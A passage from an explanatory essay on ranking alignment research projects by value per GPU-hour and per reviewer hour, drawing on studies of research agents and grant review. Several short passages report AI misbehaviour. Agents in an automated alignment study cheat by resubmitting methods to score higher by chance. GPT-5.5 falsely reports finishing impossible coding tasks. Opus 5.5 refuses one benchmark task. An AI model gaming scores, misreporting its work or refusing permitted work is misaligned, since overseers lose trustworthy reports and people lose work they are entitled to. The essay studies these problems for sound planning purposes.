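Much depends on the auditors, and Kanke tested them once. Another model planted one defect in a copy of each of ten finished experiments. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the ten copies and none of the originals. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny and comes from a single paper. Pairs of auditors agreed moderately about research value, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly about whether an experiment had followed its plan, with a kappa of 0.09 to 0.32.

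No person checked these labels, and two of the three auditors were among the models under study. The audits are decent evidence about whether an experiment ran properly, but they can't show whether human experts would have valued it or whether anyone later used the result. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully.

### Feasibility is easier to predict than importance

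One remedy for unreliable judges is to train them on the outcomes of earlier proposals. In *HARPA*, Vasu, Jansen and colleagues (2025) had an agent attempt 1,222 proposals, of which 29% succeeded, 52% failed, and the rest had unclear results. They trained a small model on these outcomes and showed it pairs of proposals, one that had succeeded and one that had failed. The model picked the successful proposal 81% of the time, compared with 52% for the same model without the training.

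"Success" here means only that the agent carried out the experiment faithfully, even if the hypothesis was false and the result useless. When asked which of two proposals was more interesting, the trained model agreed with a stronger model only 55% of the time. In the formula for expected value, such a scorer could therefore help estimate the chance of a clear result, but hardly the chance that the result changes a decision. The 81% may also be too high for a judgment made in advance. Vasu and colleagues describe the model as receiving data from the execution along with the proposals, even at test time, and those data may have contained information about the outcome.

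People can judge feasibility too, at least on average. In a study by Vasu and colleagues, 12 experts rated one system's proposals 0.78 points more feasible than another's on a ten-point scale. The agent later carried out 20 of the higher-rated system's 40 proposals and 11 of the other's 40.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that researchers who didn't know the source of the ideas rated a model's as more novel than those of human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas of both kinds, and each spent more than 100 hours on the work. When other experts reviewed the finished projects, scores had fallen much more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the model's ideas no longer had an advantage.

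This failure differed from the disagreements in TASTE because the readers as a group had overrated the model's ideas. Adding more readers would not have corrected it. An organization whose agents write most of its proposals should expect the same problem and might check whether its agent-written projects disappoint more often than the others.

### Grant panels

Funding agencies have been ranking proposals for much longer. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications. However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other, which is harder than telling good proposals from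 bad ones.

Scores from whole panels do carry some information. Danielle Li and Leila Agha, in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 grants that the same agency awarded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications, after they had allowed for the applicants' earlier records. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall then reanalyzed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%, and found that the scores were a poor guide to which of those would be productive. The two results are compatible if panels can separate strong proposals from weak ones but can't order the strong ones. (Both studies count citations, and neither can say what the rejected proposals would have produced.)

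A difference of 15% is also small compared with the differences in resource use. Among the six proposals, the largest needs 80 times as many GPU-hours as the smallest, while the highest value is only three times the lowest. The ranking per GPU-hour therefore depends mostly on GPU-hours, which an organization can at least check afterwards.

Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke took the panel scores of 2,705 proposals to Australia's main funder of health research and repeatedly drew from them at random to imitate panels with different members. About 9% of the proposals won funding in every draw and 61% won it in none. For the remaining 29%, the decision depended on who was on the panel.

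### The optimizer's curse

Noise in the estimates can change the order of a ranked list, and it also makes the top of the list look better than it is. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the second effect in a 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is usually too high, because a proposal is more likely to come first if its estimate contains a large error in its favor.

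Suppose six projects are all truly worth 30 points, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest of the six estimates will average about 55. An organization that picks that project expects 55 points and gets 30, even though none of its estimators was biased. With three projects the highest estimate would average 47, so the shortfall grows with the number of proposals, which matters when agents can write hundreds of them.

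The correction is to move each estimate toward the average for comparable projects, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimates are:

Corrected value = average + weight × (estimate − average)

Weight = true spread² / (true spread² + error spread²)

Suppose past projects had an average true value of 30 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in estimates have a standard deviation of 20. The weight is 10² / (10² + 20²), or 0.2. A project estimated at 70 is 40 points above average, so its corrected value is 30 + 0.2 × 40, or 38.

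Two reviewers with this much noise would agree on about 56% of pairs, slightly more than the TASTE researchers did before their discussions, so those numbers may not be too pessimistic. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the weight equals the correlation between their separate scores for the same proposals, so an organization can estimate it from its own files. A few dozen old proposals with two scores each would give a rough figure.

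Averaging independent estimates from four reviewers halves the error spread to 10, which raises the weight to 0.5 and the corrected value of the 70-point project to 50. The gain is smaller if the reviewers make the same mistakes, which Si's studies suggest they sometimes do.

If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the ranking by total value. It can still change the ranking by value per unit of the resource, because it shrinks the differences in value but doesn't change resource use. Here are the six proposals again, with their values treated as estimates from one such reviewer.

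| Proposal | Estimated value | Corrected value | Estimated value per 1,000 GPU-hours | Corrected value per 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Interpretability of a large model | 60 | 36 | 10 | 6 |
| B. Replication of safety results | 20 | 28 | 40 | 56 |
| C. Oversight with a weaker judge | 45 | 33 | 15 | 11 |
| D. Threat-model paper | 24 | 28.8 | 240 | 288 |
| E. Agents searching for scored fixes | 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
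| F. Pretraining-data study | 48 | 33.6 | 6 | 4.2 |

A falls below E because its earlier lead came from a high estimate that the organization has little reason to trust. If the estimates were even noisier, all six corrected values would approach 30, and ranking by value per GPU-hour would put the projects that need the fewest GPU-hours first.

That would be a mistake if big projects are worth more. Correcting every estimate toward the same average assumes that a 100-hour project and an 8,000-hour project are equally valuable until someone reads the proposals. If there are enough projects of similar size and type, it is better to use their average. If projects above 5,000 GPU-hours had been worth 50 points on average, A's corrected value would be 52, or 8.7 per thousand GPU-hours, putting it back ahead of E. The weight also depends on how much projects truly differ. If the best are worth ten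 or a hundred times as much as the typical one, a high estimate should be trusted more, and the organization should apply the correction to the logarithms of the values.

### Coarse bands and the cut-off

With a weight of 0.2, a proposal's exact rank means very little. If one project has an estimate of 70 and another has 60, the first has about a 56% chance of being better. Even a 40-point lead, 70 against 30, raises that only to 74%. Ranking 30 proposals from 1 to 30 therefore implies more precision than the judges have. Three bands reflect their precision better: proposals to fund, proposals to reject, and proposals near the cut-off that deserve another look.

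Most of the judging effort should go to the proposals near the cut-off. In the Australian data, 61% of proposals never won funding and 9% always did, so another reading of those would have changed nothing. On the organization's GPU list, the cut-off falls between C and A, so a second opinion on either of them is worth more than one on D or B.

TASTE suggests how to get that opinion. Two reviewers score the proposal separately, note how confident they are, discuss it, and score it again. If both are confident and still agree, the organization can act on the result. If two proposals remain close after that, the organization can choose between them with a coin toss, which takes less time than another meeting. If the reviewers disagree because they predict different experimental results, more discussion probably won't help, but a pilot might.

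## Estimating the GPU-hours a project will use

The six proposals differ far more in GPU-hours than in value, so a bad estimate of GPU-hours can move a proposal further in the ranking than a bad estimate of its value. The easiest mistake is probably to leave out the runs that lead up to the one that produces the final result.

### What to count

A project uses a GPU-hour whenever it keeps one GPU from other work for an hour. The estimate should therefore include tuning, evaluation, failed runs, baselines (existing methods that serve as a comparison) and GPUs that the project reserves but leaves idle. It should also include repeats with different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training, because a single run may just be lucky. Suppose one training run for proposal C takes 60 GPU-hours. C's total of 3,000 might break down like this:

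| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| New method, 5 seeds | 300 |
| Three baselines, 5 seeds each | 900 |
| Tuning, 15 trial runs | 900 |
| Evaluation | 400 |
| Failed runs | 300 |
| Reserved but idle | 200 |
| Total | 3,000 |

If the proposer counted only one run of the new method, C would score 750 points per thousand GPU-hours and top the list. With all of the project's GPU-hours included, it scores 15 and comes third.

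Real projects can be just as lopsided. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the GPU time behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models. The final training runs used 18% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, and experiments, failed runs and tuning used the rest. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, had access to the training logs of Moshi, a speech model that took about 3 million GPU-hours. Final training took less than 4% of them, debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and safety analyses and ablations (runs that remove one part of a system to test its effect) took 11%.

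Projects that try new ideas need more trial runs. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for Moshi's fairly standard language model, but about 40 times for the novel main model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) had earlier estimated the total at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, which would have been too low for either part of Moshi.

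The right multiplier also depends on what the proposer has already counted. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports about 34,000 GPU-hours for the experiments in the paper and about 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs. So a proposer who has listed every planned experiment might add half to the total, while one who has counted only the final run may need to multiply by five or more. These projects all trained models from scratch, and testing an existing model probably takes less trial and error.

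Idle GPUs are easy to miss because many logs record only running jobs. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), for instance, adds up the running times of single-GPU jobs on a machine with eight GPUs, instead of multiplying the elapsed time by eight. This method is right if other people can use the free GPUs, but not if the project has all eight to itself. Idle time that the work itself causes also belongs in the estimate. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the GPUs that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for other GPUs to generate text.

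Hours on different chips aren't interchangeable. Morrison and colleagues list 4.9 million hours on AMD chips separately from the hours on the Nvidia H100s they used for training, because the two kinds of chip do different amounts of work per hour.

### GPU-hours and elapsed time

One GPU for 100 hours and 100 GPUs for one hour both come to 100 GPU-hours. With the single GPU, a researcher can run 20 five-hour experiments in series, using the results of each to design the next. With 100 GPUs for an hour, the researcher can run many short experiments in parallel, but can't use any of the results to choose the others.

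A project can also be infeasible because it would take too long. Proposal A's 6,000 GPU-hours would take 250 days on one GPU, so A can finish within a quarter only with at least three GPUs running at once.

Using more GPUs can also raise the total GPU-hours. One task in *ComputeWise*, a 2026 benchmark for research agents, needs forty evaluations that take 36 GPU-hours altogether, but one of them takes 8.1 hours and can't be split. Four GPUs can finish everything in about nine hours, which uses 36 GPU-hours. Eight GPUs would still take 8.1 hours, and if the project kept all eight until the end, it would use 65 GPU-hours to finish about an hour sooner. A proposal should therefore state how many GPUs the project will hold and for how long, as well as the total.

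### Busy GPUs and useful GPUs

Agents that choose their own experiments can also run unnecessary ones. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models research tasks and simulated GPUs. The simulator replays recorded training runs at their original speed and returns their results, so the researchers knew the right answers in advance. Across 148 runs, 52% of GPU time went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%.

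Each task's instructions determine which jobs are needed. Some require a full table of results, so every job is needed. Others give a rule for making a decision. In one such task, the agent must choose among nine optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model as it trains. An optimizer passes if it takes no more than 25% longer than the baseline and reaches a sufficiently lower loss, a measure of the model's error. Within half an hour of training, it is clear that eight of the nine can't pass, so finishing their runs can't affect the choice. Applying the rule takes only 15.4 of the 70.6 GPU-hours of work on offer.

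The researchers wrote a schedule that includes only the needed work. They counted an agent's busy GPU time as needed up to the total in that schedule, and as unneeded beyond it. This method compares only totals, so an agent that ran the wrong jobs for the right number of hours would look better than it should.

On the optimizer task, Claude Opus 5.5 ran all fifty available training runs to the end. It kept the GPUs busy 93% of the time and gave the right answer after 19 hours. The careful schedule took four hours. Across the benchmark, 24 runs kept the GPUs at least 90% busy, and 16 of those still took at least 1.25 times as long as the comparison schedule. Telling two of the models to keep every GPU busy raised their share of unneeded work from 21% to 26%.

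Idle time also made a large difference. In two runs of another task, Opus 5.5 trained the same 16 models and reached a correct answer, but one run took 6.9 GPU-hours and the other took 14.7. In the slower run, all four GPUs sat idle for two hours between batches of training.

The 52% figure doesn't justify doubling every agent's estimate, because Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents wasted time and simple fixes failed. They therefore don't know how common such waste is. Their comparison schedules also used information that the agents lacked, such as the length of each job. In the remedy they tested, the agent had to write down, before starting any job, which jobs the answer needed and which early results would make others unnecessary. A program then ran the plan. This removed more than 80% of the extra time across five models. Writing the same list also gives a proposer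 most of what a GPU budget needs.

### How far estimates miss

Even with a complete list of jobs, somebody has to guess how long each one will take. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), Sheinberg, Gupta and Li studied 7,399 jobs run on a university's GPU cluster over ten days in 2024. Only about 20% of the requested times were within a factor of two of the actual time, and 34% of jobs ran until they hit their time limit.

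People may forecast better than their requested times suggest. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) explains that a requested time is the maximum the cluster allows a job to run. Users therefore have good reason to ask for more than they expect to need. Some jobs are also designed to save their progress and run until they reach the limit. The data are better evidence against copying requested times into an organization's GPU estimates than against its researchers' ability to make better estimates when asked.

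Agents also misjudge how long jobs will take. On one *ComputeWise* task, every plan understated the longest job relative to its other estimates, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. Timing two examples from each of the forty evaluations would have ranked them correctly by length and added only 0.3% to the compute used, although real jobs run less regularly than simulated ones.

The largest runs deserve the most careful estimates. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes the jobs that one language-model project ran on an 800-GPU cluster. Single-machine jobs made up 76.9% of all jobs but used 1.8% of the GPU time, while the largest 3.3% of jobs used 73.3%. Doubling the estimate for every single-machine job would hardly have changed the estimated total, but a 20% error on the largest jobs would have changed it by about 15%.

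Multiplying the number of jobs by their median duration can greatly underestimate their total running time. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a record of jobs from Alibaba's clusters in which the median declared duration was 0.42 hours and the mean was 5.15 hours. For those jobs, the estimate would be about one-twelfth of the total.

There is no standard allowance for failed jobs. Konishi and colleagues found that 16.9% of jobs failed but used only 0.3% of the GPU time, because most of them failed early. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) reports that failed jobs used 9.3% of the GPU time on one group of clusters and more than a third on another. An organization's own logs are a better basis for an allowance than any of these figures.

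### Dividing averages

When it is uncertain how many GPU-hours a project will use, the ratio should be its expected value divided by its expected GPU-hours. Averaging the ratios for each possible number of GPU-hours instead makes such projects look too good.

Suppose proposal E uses 1,000 GPU-hours if its agents find a fix quickly and 7,000 if they find it slowly, with equal probability, and is worth 30 points either way. Its expected use is 4,000 GPU-hours, so its ratio is 7.5 points per thousand GPU-hours. Averaging the ratios for the two outcomes, 30 and 4.3, gives 17.1 and would rank E above C, which scores 15.

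Suppose the organization can run many projects like these from a common budget of 24,000 GPU-hours. It could run six projects like E, three quick and three slow, and get 180 points, or eight projects like C and get 360. The average of the ratios gives the quick and slow projects equal weight, but the slow ones use 21,000 of the 24,000 GPU-hours. Proposals should be ranked by average value divided by average GPU-hours, because total value divided by total GPU-hours approaches that ratio over many projects.

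The average isn't enough for a single project with a hard limit. If the organization has only 6,000 GPU-hours, E has an even chance of running out before it finds a fix, so its expected value is below 30.

### Who designs the experiments

The number of GPU-hours needed to answer a question also depends on who chooses the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, *TasteVal*, measures this on eight tasks that include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The researcher, who may be a person or a model, has 40 hours on one H100 GPU and describes each experiment to a coding agent, which runs it and reports the result. Every researcher uses the same coding agent. Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two per task, and the best expert attempt on each task became the baseline.

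The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain result and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks. (Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, so its score comes from the other seven.)

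A GPU estimate therefore needs to specify who will design the experiments. If E's 4,000 GPU-hours assume that Opus 5.5 will, then with a multiplier of 2.3 a human expert would need 9,200, and E would fall from 7.5 points per thousand GPU-hours to 3.3, behind F. The multiplier's interval gives a range of 4,600 to about 17,500 GPU-hours for the human expert. When GPUs are scarce, running the same model at a cheaper setting can also be a mistake, because it can increase the GPU time needed. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.29 at maximum reasoning effort and 0.58 at low effort, so it needed more than twice as much GPU time at low effort.

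If a better designer reduced the GPU-hours needed for all six proposals by the same factor, their order wouldn't change, but the factor would probably vary between proposals. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers roughly halved, although with so few tasks this could be chance. An organization might reasonably expect a model to save more GPU time on E, where a benchmark scores every attempt, than on A, where progress is harder to measure.

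Opus 5.5 also took 19 hours to do four hours' work in *ComputeWise*. The two results are compatible because Pakhomov and colleagues compared it with a carefully written schedule, while Jaffe and Sherburn compared it with people. *TasteVal* also counts GPU time only while the GPU is busy. The median model run lasted 48 hours and the median expert worked for 67, although neither could use more than 40 GPU-hours. If nobody else can use the GPU while the researcher is thinking, the estimate should include those idle hours.

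A model may appear to need fewer GPU-hours partly because it skips repeat runs. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest experts measured how much results varied from run to run in their first experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. This may do little harm on a benchmark, because a separate test determines the final score. But the result of an alignment project is often a claim about whether a method works, and supporting that claim requires repeats. Halving the random error in an average takes four times as many runs, so repeats can add many GPU-hours.

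### When a smaller model will do

Studying the question on a smaller model may save the most GPU-hours. In *LinMix*, training a model with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes 1.7 GPU-hours, while training one with 4 billion takes about 1,700, roughly a thousand times as many.

A version that costs a tenth as much has the better ratio if it keeps more than a tenth of the value. Proposal F, the pretraining-data study, is worth 48 points and needs 8,000 GPU-hours. If a small-model version needed 800 and kept 30% of the value, F's ratio would rise from 6 points per thousand to 18, enough to pass C. Some value is lost because people are less willing to change a decision about a large model on the strength of a small one. (Running the small version as a pilot for the full one is a separate use.)

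F suits this treatment because choosing between sets of training data requires knowing only how they rank. The organization can check whether the ranking stays the same across two or three small model sizes before relying on it at a larger one. This check can miss a change in ranking that appears only in much larger models.

The small model must also be able to do the task. If it scores at chance with both of two training methods, the tie doesn't show which method would work better in a large model. When Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used small models to make decisions about large ones in *Olmo 3*, the small models did no better than chance on some tests, and on others the differences between them were too small to separate from noise. The team combined related tests into one score, developed substitute measures for small models, and either added examples to the noisiest tests or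 dropped them.

This shortcut won't work for Proposal A if its question is about the inner workings of one particular large model. The shortcut is also riskier than it looks for Proposal C, which tests whether a weaker model can reliably judge a stronger one. An organization could run that test on two small models in few GPU-hours. But if the stronger model is too weak to fool the judge, the judge will look reliable, and the result might not hold for the models the organization is worried about.

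## Counting the reviewer hours a project will use

Running proposal C on small models would save GPU-hours, but a senior researcher would still have to judge the result. Reviewer hours are probably easier to undercount than GPU-hours, because a cluster logs every job but almost nobody records how long a colleague spent thinking about a result.

### Where senior time goes

The 30 reviewer hours for proposal C might break down like this:

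| Work | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|
| Turning the concern into a precise question | 5 |
| Approving the design | 4 |
| Checking results that prove unusable | 9 |
| Checking the final result | 6 |
| Deciding what the result means for larger models | 6 |
| Total | 30 |

If a proposer counted only the hours for checking the final result, C would score 7.5 points per reviewer hour and rank first. Counting all 30 hours lowers its score to 1.5 and puts it fourth.

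*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that alignment research lacks precise questions and strategic judgment more than it lacks people to run experiments. Africa's team was considering five research agendas, and three of them still lacked the right questions. Africa expected AI to make this work about twice as fast, with no larger change within 18 months, but called the quantitative evidence thin.

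Deciding what to believe also takes time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) lists judgments that people still have to make when agents run the experiments, including whether a finding carries over to new settings and whether the agents improved the property that matters or only the metric meant to measure it.

The ratio should count only the hours that approving the project would add. Time already spent reading proposals can't be recovered whichever project is approved, so the organization should subtract it from the quarter's capacity instead. If agents wrote 200 proposals and four reviewers each spent ten minutes on every one, as in TASTE, the reading would take 133 hours, more than three times the 40 hours the invented organization has.

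According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), the time needed to check a result depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, how much the reviewer knows and what would follow from an error. The result's length has little effect. Checking takes reviewers' time even if the result proves sound. In a survey cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output.

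An estimate should also state how thorough the check will be. Reading a write-up may take an afternoon, while repeating the work can take years. *The second half of harness design* (2026) describes a project that set out to replicate 193 cancer-biology experiments and took an average of 197 weeks and $52,574 per replicated paper. The original data were public for only four of the experiments.

### Outputs that turn out to be worthless

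Suppose agents produce 200 outputs, of which 20 are good, and a reviewer needs 2 hours to check each output. The reviewer spends 400 hours to find 20 good results, or 20 hours per good result. A proposer who budgets 2 hours per good result underestimates the reviewer time by a factor of ten.

Now suppose a cheap filter, such as an automatic test, passes 80% of the good outputs and 20% of the bad ones. The reviewer sees 16 good outputs and 36 bad ones. Checking all 52 takes 104 hours, or 6.5 hours per good result, and the organization loses 4 good results. In general:

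Hours per good result = hours per check × (1 + bad outputs checked / good outputs checked)

Whether the 4 lost results are worth recovering depends on what else the reviewer could do. Finding them would mean checking all 148 rejected outputs, which would take 296 hours, or 74 hours per result. If the reviewer could instead work on projects like C, at 1.5 points an hour, those 74 hours would produce 111 points, so the search is justified only if a recovered result is worth more than 111 points.

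It's hard to measure how many good outputs a filter rejects. Only 4 of the 148 rejects are good, so a reviewer who checked 15 of them at random would probably find none. Running the filter on old outputs of known quality would be quicker.

A real project produced numbers close to these. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that when Google DeepMind's system attempted open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". That is 13 solutions, so at 2 hours per check each would have cost about 31 hours. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that for eight of the 13 problems, the literature already contained a solution. If only the five apparently new ones count, the cost rises to 80 hours each. (The 2 hours are still invented, and checking a research-level proof may well take longer.)

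Whole papers may take even more reviewer time. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers without human help, at about $1,120 each. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, and 16 papers had an average rating at the acceptance threshold. That is about 18 reviews per acceptable paper, even though the system had already screened its proposals automatically for quality.

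Fourteen of those 16 papers had only one reviewer. The 95 papers with two or three reviewers received 237 reviews, and just two of them reached the threshold. No reviewer gave any paper more than the threshold score, so a paper with three reviews needed that score from all three. The number of reviews per acceptable paper therefore depends heavily on how many reviewers have to agree.

In mathematics, formal verification can spare reviewers most of this checking. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems attempted 68 open Erdős problems at $300 per attempt, and a computer formally verified every solution. At a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000, but the failed attempts use almost no reviewer time. Experts still have to work out what the successful proofs mean.

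### A project designed to need little review

Some alignment projects can also rely on automatic tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The project resembles proposal E.

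For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if any of them did not improve. The agents could see each other's results.

Chen and colleagues used several safeguards instead of a human reader. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. Other models compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules. Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether an improvement carried over to new material.

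The best reported method for each failure came from roughly 150 scored attempts. If a reviewer had spent 2 hours on each attempt, reviewing the attempts for one failure would have taken 300 hours. Training the 150 models took about 75 GPU-hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher earned in an eight-hour day.

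On the hidden benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Its advantage also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison with people favors the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents learned from every score. The agents' result is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so the optimizer's curse inflates it. If all the methods were equally good, the highest score would be more than 2.5 standard errors too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks and refine the methods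 that agents find.

The hidden benchmarks deal with much of the selection problem. But Chen and colleagues also used them to choose which leading method to test further, so they used a separate automated audit, Petri, for the final test. In that audit, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure. The same Claude model was both auditor and judge in Petri, so it may miss the same problems as the Claude agents that designed the methods.

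Automatic checks can also miss things a person would notice. The version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten still passed the check for lost abilities, because it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but nobody knows how much it missed. The cheating it caught was mostly agents resubmitting the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

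The design also moves some of the reviewing to the start of the project. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. With four to six benchmarks per failure, that comes to 200 to 300 items, which would take 7 to 10 hours at two minutes each. Using only one benchmark would save time, but Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark didn't generalize.

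The estimate of 6 reviewer hours for Proposal E therefore holds only if trustworthy benchmarks already exist. If the organization has to spend another 8 hours validating them, E falls from 5 points per reviewer hour to 2.1, behind F and A. A second project on the same fault could reuse the benchmarks and would return to 5 points per reviewer hour.

### Work that is hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. Experts can reliably agree on whether a crisp task, such as a proof, has succeeded. Fuzzy tasks have no clear test of success, though people may still judge some of them well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

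They argue that such tasks are common in alignment because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see what it does. Researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behavior of weaker models, and then have to judge how much these reveal about the model they care about. If they judge wrongly, they may not notice until after deployment.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find, even if no agent is deceptive. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. And as agents produce more work, reviewers have less time for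 each piece.

The filter calculation shows why the first reason matters. Of the 52 outputs that pass the filter, 36 are bad. If the reviewer catches 90% of these, about 4 of the 20 accepted results are bad. But the bad outputs that pass the filter may be the most convincing ones. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the organization accepts 18 bad results and 16 good ones after the same 104 hours of review.

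Errors can also be correlated. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Checking the papers one at a time won't reveal that they share an assumption, so a project that adds an eleventh paper should include time to examine what it shares with the others.

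Using a different model as the reviewer may not help much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when AI checks AI, shared blind spots create false confidence. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, cites some evidence for shared errors from a study of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

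Bowkis and colleagues present an argument and don't measure how often undetected errors occur in alignment research, which is hard to do by definition. They do cite failures that developers have measured, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29% of samples that it had finished an impossible coding task. They say that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. One way they propose to save reviewer time is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new outputs. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these outputs, to test how much information they kept. Nobody has yet shown that this works.

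### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU credits to answer each. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

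They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned promising ideas after small tests and presented weak negative results as important findings. The authors found a few minor results interesting, though.

The study covers only two papers because grading took experts days. The organization would have spent several days of its scarcest reviewers' time and gained little, so the ratio would be low. These reviewers had already worked on the same questions for months, and an ordinary reviewer might have needed longer or missed the problems. An hour from a senior researcher in another specialty isn't a full substitute for an hour of theirs.

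A filter might have saved those days. The agents had another copy of the model review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It seems to pass few bad papers, but Kirgis and colleagues had no good papers to test it on, so it may simply reject everything. A different automatic reviewer recommended acceptance for early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

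Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate. The graders knew an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated most of the failures on one of the questions, but stronger models have appeared since.

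### When reviewers fall behind

Reviewers may not spend the hours a project needs, even if the estimate is accurate. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if researchers write *k* times as many papers and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewing time available per paper falls to 1/*k* of what it was.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

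The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic review rose from 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

The drop in review didn't obviously lower quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by more bug fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or the automatic reviewers were good enough. He and colleagues caution that their measures could miss defects and hard-to-maintain code, and that the company was an unusually favorable case.

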